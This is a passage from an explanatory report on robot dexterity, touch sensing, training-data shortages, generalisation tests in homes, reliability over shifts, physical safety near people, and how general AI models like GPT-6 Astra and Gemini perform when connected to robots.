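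Its best result outside the laboratory was 96% in a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. An Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. This work is useful, but it is mostly picking and placing, which two-fingered grippers already did fairly well. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the models had improved greatly after a few weeks of additional training.

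DeepMind's staff were more cautious than its product page. In UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, Kanishka Rao, a director of robotics at the company, expected the remaining 4% to be difficult, and Parada said that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy at particular jobs and the ability to do many different ones. People face little of this trade-off, since learning to sort brackets does not make anyone worse at tying bows. To support the claim of human-level dexterity, DeepMind would need to report how well people do the same 200 tasks, both with their own hands and while operating the robot's.

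### What the hand feels

About 17,000 nerve fibres carry touch signals from the hairless skin of one human hand, and they are densest in the fingertips. Some respond to steady pressure and edges, some to stretching of the skin, and some to the slight flutter of an object starting to slip. Others detect fast vibrations, which let a person feel through a screwdriver when its tip enters the slot. Separate fibres sense temperature and pain, and receptors in the muscles and joints signal the position of the fingers.

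Grip force shows why this information is useful. To hold an object of mass m between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force N of at least

N = mg/(2μ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction, a measure of how well the surfaces grip each other. For a half-kilogram bottle with μ = 0.5, each finger needs about 5 newtons. If the bottle is wet and μ falls to 0.2, each needs about 12. A camera can see that a bottle is there, but it can hardly measure μ. A person feels the first tiny slips and presses just hard enough. A robot without touch has to guess, and a guess that is safe for a wet bottle may crush a paper cup.

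The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that human dexterity depends on touch. He described an experiment in which someone took a match from a box and lit it, then took about four times as long to do it again with anaesthetised fingertips. He argued that companies training humanoids on videos of people record where the hands go but not what they feel. Neural networks learned speech and vision from enormous amounts of data, but engineers already had good ways to capture sound and images and put them into a suitable form. Engineers have no comparable tradition for touch, so Brooks did not expect more video to produce dexterous robots.

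The experiment is good evidence that touch helps, but it does not show that dexterity is impossible without it, since the person with numb fingers did light the match. Surgeons have also tied stitches for many years using robots that gave them no sense of touch, by watching how the thread and tissue moved. Force feedback did help in the household teleoperation tests. Brooks is probably right that robots without touch will be slower and less reliable at delicate work, but he may underestimate how much they can do with cameras.

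Other researchers responded by giving learned policies a sense of touch. The Humanoid Transformer with Touch Dreaming, from 2026, takes readings from touch sensors in addition to camera images and joint angles. During training it has to predict the forces and touch signals that will follow, as well as the right movements. In outline, the training minimises

action error + λ × touch-prediction error

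where λ sets how much the touch predictions count. A policy that can predict how a towel will feel when the fingers close on it has had to learn something about contact that the movements alone might not have taught it. This does not contradict Brooks's view that touch is essential. It does count against his pessimism about learning from touch, because it treats touch signals as one more kind of data for a neural network.

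The robotics company Genesis AI worked on recording touch. It developed its 2026 model GENE-26.5 together with a robot hand shaped like a human one and a glove that records what the wearer's hand does. If the glove and the robot hand match closely, a person can produce training data on both movement and contact by working normally. Whether this answers Brooks depends on how much the touch data contributes. The company could measure this by training the same model with and without the touch readings and comparing success rates on tasks such as screwing in a bulb.

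The sensors also remain a problem. Some robots use pads whose electrical properties change under pressure. Others have a soft gel fingertip with a tiny camera behind it that photographs how the gel deforms, which can reveal very fine texture. But soft surfaces wear out, and designers have to fit the sensors and their wiring into a finger that bends thousands of times a day. Many robots have sensors only at the fingertips, while people also feel with their palms and the sides of their fingers.

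The Economist, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times, states that top robot hands match or surpass human dexterity, but it also cites Ludovic Righetti's remark that they lack the sensitivity of human hands. The two claims are compatible if "dexterity" means how the hand can move. The SharpaWave hand has 22 degrees of freedom, which is close to the human hand's count, usually put between the low and high twenties depending on how much of the wrist is included. In ordinary use, though, dexterity means what someone can do with a hand, which also depends on sensing and control. Righetti's point is more important for judging AI, because many current policies would make no use of better sensors. The model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, for example, lists only text, images and joint readings as inputs. Perfect touch sensing in the hand would make no difference to that policy until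 its developers added touch as an input and collected recordings that included it.

### The shortage of training data

William Shi of AgiBot blamed the slow progress of robots on a lack of data. A large language model might plausibly be trained on ten trillion words, which a person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 76,000 years to read. By comparison, 500 robots, each controlled by operators for 2,000 hours a year, would produce a million hours (114 years) of recordings annually, and every hour would require a robot and a paid operator. The comparison is rough because a minute of video and joint angles contains far more numbers than a minute of reading, although many of them are repetitive.

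Developers use four main sources of data to make up the shortage. None of them is cheap, plentiful and complete.

| Source | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Camera images and the exact commands that moved the robot | Slow and expensive; usually no touch |
| Wearable devices | Hand movements, and sometimes forces, during normal work | The wearer's body differs from the robot's |
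| Human video | A huge variety of people, places and tasks | No commands and no forces; fingers often hidden |
| Simulation | Almost unlimited practice, with exact measurements | Inaccurate contact, cloth and liquids |

Teleoperation records what the robot sensed together with what it did next, which is the data a policy needs to learn by imitation. But people work much more slowly through a robot than by hand, so an hour of recording contains relatively few completed movements. Operators also tend to succeed, and a robot does not learn from recordings of successes how to recover after dropping something.

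A wearable device, such as a sensor glove or a hand-held copy of the robot's gripper with a camera attached, lets people record their movements without a robot, in their own kitchens and at close to natural speed. The developers then have to translate the movements to the robot, which cannot reproduce all of them. A person may twist an elbow in a way the robot cannot, or hold a needle between fingertips narrower than the robot's.

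Human video is the only source of robot training data that comes close to text in quantity. First-person video is the most useful kind, because a camera on someone's head records roughly what a humanoid's cameras would. *HuGe* tests training that relies mainly on first-person demonstrations by people and uses robot data to adapt the policy to the robot's body and to particular tasks. It applies this training to three existing types of VLA without changing their design, so any improvement must come from the data and the training. But video doesn't show how much force people use, such as how hard they squeeze a jar when opening it.

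Simulation worked very well for running, where the main contact is between a foot and a hard floor. It works less well for hands, because the outcome may depend on how a plastic bag crumples or how a fingertip flattens. Simulations have become easier to make. Infobae reports that, for Gemini Robotics 2.5, DeepMind's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon generated thousands of simulations from one real scene and helped to investigate why the robot had failed. These simulations vary the position of objects, the lighting and the layout of the room, but this variety doesn't correct errors in how the simulator models a crumpling bag.

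Whether robots lack data or a good way of learning from it is partly a matter of perspective. Rao told reporters in July that robots learn much less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes. Someone who jams a light bulb in its socket backs it out, straightens it and usually gets it right the next time. A policy trained by imitation alone does not learn from jamming a bulb, because its network stays the same until the developers train it again. This supports Dwarkesh Patel's view that robotics is held back mainly by algorithms. But people who adjust this quickly have already spent many years handling objects, and nobody has yet given a robot an equivalent amount of experience that includes touch. Until someone does, it will be hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the way robots learn.

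## Unfamiliar homes and long working shifts

A cleaner can start work in a kitchen they have never seen and keep doing the job for years. Laboratory success rates are weak evidence that a robot can do either. A robot that can unscrew a light bulb in the laboratory may fail in an unfamiliar house, or on its two-hundredth bulb of the day.

### Objects, rooms, instructions and skills

Developers say that a robot generalises when it can handle something that was missing from its training. Some kinds of generalisation are much harder than others. Suppose a robot has learned to put mugs in a sink. A mug of an unfamiliar shape would be a new object, and someone else's kitchen would be a new room. "Put everything with a handle in the sink" would be a new instruction, because it asks for familiar movements in unfamiliar words. Whisking eggs would be a new skill, because the robot has never practised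 the movement. These categories overlap, since a very odd mug may require a new grip, but a robot can be good with new objects and still very bad at new skills.

### π0.5 in three homes

In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence aimed for a model that could work in new rooms with new objects, rather than one with new skills or great dexterity. Its robots had a wheeled base, a torso that moved up and down, and two arms with pincers. The training data included about 400 hours of such robots doing housework in about 100 homes.

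For the final test, researchers took the robots to three homes outside that set. They gave commands such as "place the dishes in the sink", and the model chose the steps itself, such as picking up a cup. The paper *π0.5* (2025) reports that the robots consistently succeeded in all three homes, at tasks that often took two to five minutes. But the scoring gave partial credit. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, averaged over ten trials, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%.

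The researchers used mock kitchens and bedrooms to test how much an unfamiliar room affected the model. They trained versions of it on recordings from between 3 and 104 places, keeping the amount of data the same, and compared them with a version trained on the test rooms. Scores generally rose with the number of places, and the version trained on 104 places did about as well as the one trained on the test rooms. For these tasks, an unfamiliar room was almost no longer a problem, and the remaining failures probably had other causes, such as a poor grip.

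When the robot had to put named objects into a drawer, it succeeded with 83% of objects of familiar kinds and 94% of objects of unfamiliar kinds, though the unfamiliar ones may have been easier to hold. Training the model without pictures and text from the web lowered success with unfamiliar kinds to 74% but hardly affected the familiar ones. This suggests that the model could find objects no robot had handled in training because it had learned from the web what they look like. Leaving out the recordings of stationary robots in other homes had a larger effect, lowering success with unfamiliar kinds to 31%.

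### π0.7 and the air fryer

Physical Intelligence tested π0.7, which it released in April 2026, on unfamiliar instructions. Its paper *π0.7* (2026) describes asking a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person told it what to do at each step. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports success rates of 5% without guidance and 95% with it.

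The robot lacked a plan, but it must have been able to make the necessary movements, because the coach only spoke. The company later used the coach's instructions to train the part of the system that chooses steps, and the robot then did the task much better on its own. But it had needed several coaching sessions, while many people can use an air fryer after reading the instructions once.

The task was also less new than it seemed. The researchers found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in their training data, along with some related recordings from a public collection. They describe the result as an early sign of "compositional generalization", or recombining skills learned in different tasks. The result is good evidence that π0.7 can follow new instructions given in small steps, but weaker evidence that it can invent a new skill. Exame adds that the model cannot make toast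 from start to finish on a single command.

In another test, π0.7 folded shirts with two heavy industrial arms, although the company had recorded shirt folding only with a much smaller robot. The policy succeeded as often as expert teleoperators who had an average of 375 hours' teleoperation experience but were also trying the task on the industrial arms for the first time. This test is unusually close to the conditional physical requirement, because neither the policy nor the operators had practised the task with that robot. However, it compares only success on first attempts, not speed, and the operators might have improved faster than the policy over the next hour.

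### Figure's test in 30 homes

On September 17, 2026, Figure AI released Helix 2.5, a model for its humanoid Figure 03. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes how the company tested it in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Figure had collected no data in the homes and did not adjust the model between them. Before the tests, it set aside the toys, towels and bedding it would use. An AI model and then human reviewers checked that none of these items appeared in the training data for the three tasks. The robot used whatever beds and sofas each home had.

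Figure gave no credit for partly finished tasks and counted a trial as a failure if a human intervened for safety. The success rates in the table come from NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行*.

| Task | Required result | Time limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows and both upper duvet corners in the top third of the bed, with the duvet smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 67% |
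| Folding towels | The four corners of each towel within an inch of one another | Three minutes per towel | 62% |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | One minute per toy | 40% |

Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the robot completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Tidying probably had the lowest success rate because it offered the most chances to fail. A 40% success rate for the room corresponds to about 94% for each of 14 toys, if the robot was equally likely to succeed with each toy and the failures were independent.

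Helix 2.5 and π0.5 cannot be compared directly because their scoring rules differ. A robot that put away 13 of 14 toys every time would score 93% by Physical Intelligence's method and zero by Figure's. Figure's rule is closer to what a customer wants from a finished job, but Physical Intelligence's method gives more information about a robot that nearly succeeds.

Helix 2.5 first trained on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people's everyday activities. To measure the effect, Figure trained a second policy on the same data for the three tasks but without Index, and it succeeded in about 9% of trials. Because everything else stayed the same, this is strong evidence that recordings of people can help a robot cope with unfamiliar homes. Helix 2.5 also matched the success rate of its predecessor, Helix 02, with half as much data for each task, even though Helix 02 had trained in the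 places where Figure tested it.

腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* notes that Figure calls the result "zero-shot", meaning without training for the test, but that this applies only to the homes and objects. The company had taught the robot all three tasks elsewhere, and it used a separately trained version of the model for each one. The test therefore does not cover new instructions or skills.

The tasks also appeared in Index, though none made up more than 1.90% of it, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). NOWnews reports that Index contains more than 16 million videos. If the 1.90% limit refers to the number of videos, as many as 300,000 could still show people doing one of the tasks.

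The robot was careful but slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that it took more than five minutes to fold four towels in one of Figure's videos. That is more than 75 seconds per towel, while people in the household teleoperation study folded a small towel by hand in 22 seconds. In another video, the robot failed to pick up the last item in a living room, then succeeded from a different angle. Such recovery matters more in an unfamiliar home than in a factory, because nobody has arranged the objects in the home to be easy to grasp.

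### Learning a new job

Someone who hires a robot for a new job will want to know how long it takes to learn. In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist released GEN-1, a model that learned each of several jobs from about one hour of robot data. According to Generalist's *GEN-1*, the model had first trained on more than half a million hours of people's activities, recorded with cheap wearable devices. None of this earlier data came from robots, so when GEN-1 learned to fold boxes, it was also learning to control the robot's arms.

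The half million hours were essential. GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on average across three tasks. The previous model, GEN-0, succeeded 19% of the time on the same tasks without pretraining and 64% with it. The rise from 64% to 99% came from more data, more computing power and better methods, including practice by trial and error.

People also bring earlier experience to a new job. At 16 waking hours a day, half a million hours takes about 86 years. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours and has used their hands for only part of that time. By this rough count, GEN-1 had more than four times as much experience as a 20-year-old worker before any training on robot data. But the comparison leaves out what people inherit through evolution, and the worker's experience included touch and the results of their own actions.

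At the job itself, people usually need far less than an hour of demonstrations. If folding a box takes 30 seconds, an hour contains 120 demonstrations. A new packer may watch a colleague fold one or two, fold the next one badly and get the one after that right. Becoming fast takes longer. Industrial engineers often describe the improvement with a power law,

T_n = T_1 × n^(−b)

where T_n is the time for the nth repetition and b depends on the job. With b = 0.32, a typical value for assembly work, each doubling of experience cuts the time by about 20%. A packer who took 60 seconds for the first box would take about 14 seconds for the hundredth. GEN-1 folded a box in 12.1 seconds, while GEN-0 and π0 took about 34 seconds with identical boxes. So GEN-1 may be about as fast as a practised person at this particular job, although Generalist counted only the folding itself and gave no human time.

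In August 2026, Generalist came closer to the way people learn from watching. Its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports a test on ten short tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. After a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, the model succeeded 59% of the time on average. With five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations) and a very small amount of further training, it reached 83%.

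The model kept the skill from the single demonstration only while the demonstration was part of its input, which can hold 30 seconds of recent experience. eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* explains that this is because the network itself did not change. A person who has watched someone open an unusual jar can usually open it themselves the next day.

GEN-1.5 also provides some evidence of new skills. The researchers trained it on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When they gave the robot a banana instead, it swept with that. When they gave it a dustpan, it sometimes lifted the block on the pan and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched 1.9 million recorded scenes and found no example in the training data of anyone using a dustpan that way. This is more inventive than anything in the tests in unfamiliar homes, but the company presents it only as an example,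 without a success rate. Generalist describes learning from so little data as closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows than to teaching it.

Humanoids can also learn from a modest amount of robot data. *HuGe* used 50 minutes of teleoperation and two and a half hours of human demonstrations to teach a Unitree G1 to pick up a cola can and drop it somewhere else. This followed about 2,000 hours of pretraining, a tiny fraction of GEN-1's. But moving a can is much easier than folding a box, and the policy relied on SONIC to keep the robot balanced.

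### A 99% success rate over a shift

Generalist's success rates of 99% for GEN-1 and 64% for GEN-0 are averages over only three tasks (folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners). The company also published videos of long runs on these and three other tasks. The last column of the table shows how likely each run would be if the robot's true success rate were 99%.

| Task | Success, GEN-0 | Success, GEN-1 | Run without intervention | Chance of such a run at 99% |
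|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 50% | 99% | Over 200 | 13% |
| Folding boxes | 81% | 99% | 200 | 13% |
| Packing phones | 62% | 99% | Over 100 | 37% |
| Folding T-shirts | – | – | 86 | 42% |
| Packing blocks | – | – | Over 1,800 | 1 in 70 million |
| Sorting car parts into kits | – | – | Over an hour | – |

GEN-1 must have been much more reliable than 99% at packing blocks. The other runs are about what one would expect from a robot that succeeds 99% of the time and gets a few attempts at a long run. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 does not reach 99% on every task it has tried, and that some jobs would need a higher success rate or more speed.

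Over a whole shift, 99% is less impressive than it seems. Suppose a robot repeats a task 300 times and the repetitions are independent. The expected number of failures is 300 × 0.01 = 3, and the chance of a shift without any is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. For a 95% chance of a perfect shift, the robot would have to succeed 99.983% of the time, failing about once in 5,900 attempts. At GEN-0's average of 64%, the same shift would bring 108 failures.

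How much three failures matter depends on what happens after each one. A robot that folds a box every 12.1 seconds for eight hours attempts about 2,380 boxes and fails on 24 of them. If an attendant needs two minutes to deal with each failure, the robot takes up 48 minutes of their day, and they could look after about ten robots. A robot with GEN-0's speed and success rate would take up more than five hours of the attendant's day, for about a third as many boxes. A small reduction in the failure rate can therefore determine whether a robot saves any labour. But an attendant doesn't help a household that bought a robot expecting not to have to watch it, and can't undo the damage when a failure breaks something.

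Failures are also unlikely to be independent. A worn fingertip or a change in the light may cause ten in a row. If failures come in clusters, more shifts will be perfect than calculated, but the other shifts will have more failures each. A robot can also recover from some mistakes. If GEN-1 knocks a washer out of position while sorting car parts, it can put the washer down and pick it up again, or use its other hand. People do this all the time, so counting only their finished work misses many of their small mistakes.

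Runs of an hour or two are very short compared with a working life. Figure's Helix 02 ran a logistics operation autonomously for 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour shifts. In 2025, an older Figure robot worked for about 1,250 hours over ten months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The robot placed more than 90,000 pieces of sheet metal for welding, about one every 50 seconds. A person working 40 hours a week reaches 1,250 hours in under eight months and may continue for decades. The totals do not show how often people had to help the robot.

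### Where humanoids worked in 2026

Most humanoids delivered in 2026 did not go to work in factories or homes. In an article mainly about humanoids, the Hindustan Times reports that the market research firm Counterpoint found more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of the year were for entertainment, data collection or research. The rest may not have been doing useful work either, since a shipment shows only that a customer received a robot.

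Factory work with humanoids was still largely experimental in mid-2026. The Straits Times describes the use of Boston Dynamics' Atlas at Hyundai and Hexagon Robotics' AEON at a BMW site as trials. Figure went further at Spartanburg, where it has since deployed 40 of its newer robots, according to Sacra's *Figure AI*, a profile for investors. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots of all kinds in operation in 2025. Many have repeated the same movements reliably for years, because engineers put every part exactly where the robot is programmed to reach. Robots can therefore already work long shifts, but combining this with the ability to handle unfamiliar objects and rooms is new.

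A few companies charge for housework. Tau Robotics brings a humanoid to homes in San Francisco and charges $60 an hour for cleaning. Its rival Asimov sends a human cleaner wearing sensors. The first visit is free, and later visits start at $10 an hour. Both companies want to record housework as training data, so neither price is a good measure of what the cleaning is worth. Customers may also pay for the novelty of watching a robot clean.

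Remote workers still help robots with many paid jobs. A laundry business that works with Physical Intelligence uses robots to fold customers' clothes in laundromats and homes, and it tracks how often its remote specialists have to intervene. 1X sells its household robot Neo with only basic autonomy, and owners can schedule remote supervision for harder tasks. Remote help can make an unreliable robot useful, especially if one operator can oversee several, but a stranger may look around the owner's home through the robot's cameras.

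Physical Intelligence still had no revenue in October 2026, when it was in talks with investors at a valuation of about $20 billion. "Real-world robotic applications are not easy," the company says in Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026). That month it began to offer its models to other robot developers, who can upload recordings of their own tasks and have the company adapt a model to them. The company notes in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) that developers also have to choose a suitable use and build the right hardware, and that adapting a model requires a lot of computing power and careful handling of data. An hour of robot data is therefore only part of what a robot needs to start a new job.

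### Safety near people

Factories traditionally protect people from robots by separating them. BMW added barriers and partitions for its pilot of humanoid robots, but a family can't fence off its kitchen. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* lists children, pets, stairs and hot appliances among the hazards that a household robot would face every day.

A humanoid with legs can injure someone even when its motors are off. An emergency stop can lock an industrial arm in place, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over. Figure 03 weighs 61 kg, according to Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*. If its centre of mass drops 80 cm, the fall releases about

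61 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 480 joules

which is as much energy as a 5 kg weight gains by falling almost ten metres. A falling robot would spread this over a larger area and might catch itself, but it could still seriously injure a toddler. Wheels make a robot less likely to fall, at the cost of not being able to climb stairs.

Learned policies make it harder to prove that a robot is safe. John Black of Brain Corp told The Straits Times that VLAs are "nowhere close to reaching the safety levels required", because they don't always behave the same way twice and their developers cannot fully see why they act as they do. His company makes robots for narrow jobs such as cleaning floors, so he has a commercial reason to doubt more general ones. But testing alone can't easily resolve his concern. Even if nobody was hurt in Figure's 420 trials, the true injury rate could be as high as 0.7% per task at 95%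 confidence. In a home where the robot did three tasks a day, that rate would mean nearly eight injuries a year. Showing that the rate is much lower would require many thousands of trials, ideally including some with children and pets in the room.

A separate safety controller can limit a robot's speed and force regardless of what the policy commands. These limits make the worst collisions less likely, but they also slow the robot down, and the controller can't recognise every danger. For example, a slow, gentle movement can still hurt someone if the robot is holding a pan of boiling water.

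### Wear and heat

Robots overheat and wear out. *HuGe* reports that a Unitree G1 teleoperated to collect data sometimes shut down in the middle of a demonstration because its joints were too hot. Figure's pilot at BMW revealed reliability problems in the robot's forearm and wrist electronics, which the company redesigned for its next robot. Figure 03 can run for about five hours on a charge, so it needs at least one break in an eight-hour shift.

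The movements in a job add up quickly. If folding a box bends a wire ten times, a robot that folds 2,380 boxes a day would reach Reflex's minimum of 20 million bends after about 840 shifts, or a little over three years at 250 shifts a year. This might be acceptable for a $50,000 machine if the wire is cheap and easy to replace, but a robot has many wires, gears and bearings, and any of them may fail first.

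Wear can also make a policy less accurate long before anything breaks. A loose gear lets a finger move slightly further than the same command did in training, and a fingertip worn smooth needs a firmer grip. People adjust to a stiff finger or a new pair of gloves within minutes. A robot can correct some of these errors if its cameras or joint sensors detect them, but one without touch sensors may detect the worn fingertip only when it drops something.

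## Can an AI built without a body learn to control one?

OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra for work on a computer, but by the end of autumn 2026 people had connected it to robot arms, a humanoid and a Toyota. If such a model can soon operate any robot that a person can, the dispute over whether AGI needs physical ability is mostly about timing, because a system that met a purely cognitive definition would soon meet a physical one too. If it can't, for years there will be real systems that meet a cognitive definition but not a physical one.

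DonanımHaber's *OpenAI sessizce robot eğitimi gerçekleştiriyor* reports that OpenAI set up a laboratory in San Francisco in February 2025, where about 100 people teleoperated robot arms to record tasks such as putting bread in a toaster. If Astra was trained on those recordings, it may have had some indirect experience of robots, and was not built wholly without a body. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have planned for Astra to control robots. Early in 2026 its researchers expected robotics to build on video models such as Sora, and only later found that general models could control robots directly, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). OpenAI gave this finding as its reason for breaking up its separate robotics team.

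### Three ways to connect a model to a robot

In the most direct arrangement, the model issues every movement command. It receives camera images, replies with a small movement, then repeats the process with new images. It can respond to anything it sees, but only as often as it can finish a reply. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) estimates that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second. Models that replied without prior reasoning issued one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. With a high reasoning setting, a reply typically took 15 to 60 seconds.

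The model can instead write control code, a program that turns sensor readings into commands. The program then runs without the model, hundreds of times a second if necessary. The model does its slow reasoning beforehand, when speed doesn't matter, but the program can react only to events that the model wrote it to handle. A model can also write a reward function and use it to train a policy by reinforcement learning.

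Finally, the model can direct a separate policy that someone else has trained, such as a VLA or a walking controller, which moves the robot at its own speed. DeepMind's planner works this way. It can think about the next step while the robot carries out the current one, according to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026).

A model meets part of the conditional version of the physical requirement if it issues the commands or writes the code unaided. But if it uses another company's policy to pick up a cup, it has mainly shown that it can identify the right cup.

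A cup that falls from a table 75 cm high hits the floor after

t = √(2h/g) = √(2 × 0.75/9.8) ≈ 0.39 seconds

In a test by Nvidia, Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds per reply when it issued commands directly. Even a two-second reply would be five times too slow. If the robot is deciding whether to wash a cup standing on a table, an 18-second delay only makes the task take longer. But an object moving at speed v can travel up to v × L during a delay of L, so a toddler walking at 1 metre per second could be more than 18 metres from where the model last saw them.

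A slow model can control a moving machine only if the machine waits for its commands. Srugim's *נתנו למודלי AI שונים לנהוג ברכב אמיתי* reports that in an independent project called DrivingBench, Astra steered a Toyota Corolla through 134.7 metres of traffic cones on its second attempt. The drive took 5 minutes and 22 seconds, an average of about 1.5 km/h, with a person ready at the brake. In one run by a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, the car moved for only 31 of about 190 seconds and stood still for the rest while the model computed its next command.

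### Astra with a robot arm

Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, posted the best-known demonstration a week after Astra's launch. He gave the model a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy. After five iterations the results were "astonishingly good", according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Painting suits a slow controller because the canvas stays still and the model can study a bad stroke without time pressure. A single success posted by an OpenAI employee is also weak evidence of reliability.

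Robocurve, a company that tests AI models on real robots, had Astra use two robot arms to put a red block in a bowl. Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with eight for Claude Fable 5.1, but in only two of 20 attempts at a harder task, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*.

Nvidia's researchers tested Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks with objects, without training it on any robot data. In the direct setup, Astra answered each request with movements. In the "agentic" setup, it worked in a continuous session of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The table gives the results that unwire.hk reports.

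| System | Success rate | API cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, agentic | 74.8% | $36.40 |
| Astra, direct | 66.3% | $1.96 |
| Best specialised robot model on the leaderboard | 51.0% | – |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 36.8% | – |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | – |

The 51.0% comes from the leaderboard, so Nvidia did not measure it in the same session as Astra's score. Nvidia says RoboLab ranks robot policies in much the same order as a test on physical robots, which makes Astra's lead more credible. But success rates don't measure the specialised models' greatest advantage, speed. These models compute their next movements in milliseconds.

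Some of the slowness comes from the software around the model. Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright with physical arms, then changed the controls, but not the model, so that Astra could adjust the speed of movements and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that successes rose from five in ten attempts to ten in ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The average cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72. Four minutes is still very slow for this task.

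### Show-Harness

*Show-Harness: Just a VLM Agent Can Play Robots* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines the software between model and robot more systematically. The researchers gave vision-language models (VLMs), the usual starting point for a VLA, a short list of actions, such as a step in a given direction, a small rotation, or opening or closing the gripper. An ordinary program converts each choice into a movement of the arm. A step is 4 cm long while the object is out of the wrist camera's view and 2 cm once it is visible. The model also receives a written report of the gripper's height and whether it is touching anything, and it has to check from the images that each stage is complete before starting the next.

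The main test used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model from Google that had not been trained on the robot. It had to put each of five objects (a block, a banana, a tennis ball, a teddy bear and a chess piece) on a plate or in a bowl, with ten trials for each combination. It succeeded in 89 of 100 trials, while π0.5 succeeded in 39. The gap was widest for the chess piece, which Gemini placed correctly in all 20 trials and π0.5 in two. Both models put the banana in the bowl in six of ten trials.

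This comparison puts π0.5 at some disadvantage. Chen and colleagues had trained it further on only 164 demonstrations, none of which included the chess piece or the bear. People and AI models had recorded those demonstrations in the same small steps that Show-Harness uses. More suitable training raised π0.5's score from 18% to 62% on two tasks that needed more precision, stacking blocks and inserting a peg. Gemini scored 82% on them without any training, after the researchers shortened its steps to 1 cm.

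Berman and colleagues had tested the same Gemini model in a study two months earlier, in which no model completed more than 5.5% of a set of simulated kitchen tasks by direct control. Those models had to express every movement as seven numbers. The tasks also differed, so the interface may not explain the whole difference. But the interface also affected results within Berman and colleagues' own tests. When they gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a cursor that it could place on the gripper camera's image to read off the object and distance at that point, its success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%. A poor result with one interface is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot control a robot.

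In another, less encouraging Show-Harness experiment, the researchers replaced the names of the six directions with arbitrary symbols and left Gemini to find out what each one did by trying it and comparing the images before and after. It identified 23.3% of the symbols correctly, compared with about 17% for blind guessing, and completed one task in 20. A person with an unlabelled remote control would work this out in a minute or so. Learning to use an unfamiliar body involves this kind of discovery, and Gemini could hardly do it even for six directions. Newer models may be better at it, since Astra worked out the unexplained controls of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

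Show-Harness has so far worked mainly with arms that have simple grippers and no sense of touch, not with humanoids or dexterous hands.

### Programs for robot dogs, drones and humanoids

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether its model Claude could help people who were not roboticists program a robot dog. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split eight employees into two teams of four, gave only one team access to Claude, and asked both to make the dog fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its largest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the dog and its sensors, which the other team managed only after a hint. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball autonomously.

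With only two teams, one lucky guess about how to connect to the dog could have changed the result. The sequel is more informative because no human team took part. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7, and a researcher only plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181. Opus 4.7 averaged under ten minutes over three trials.

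Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. Its program could walk the robot dog behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People using the manufacturer's controller had learned to do this with some practice, by watching where the ball rolled and correcting the next nudge. The tasks Opus 4.7 did so quickly, such as reading the camera and detecting the ball, are mostly ordinary programming. The model also didn't have to make the dog walk, because the manufacturer had already solved that problem.

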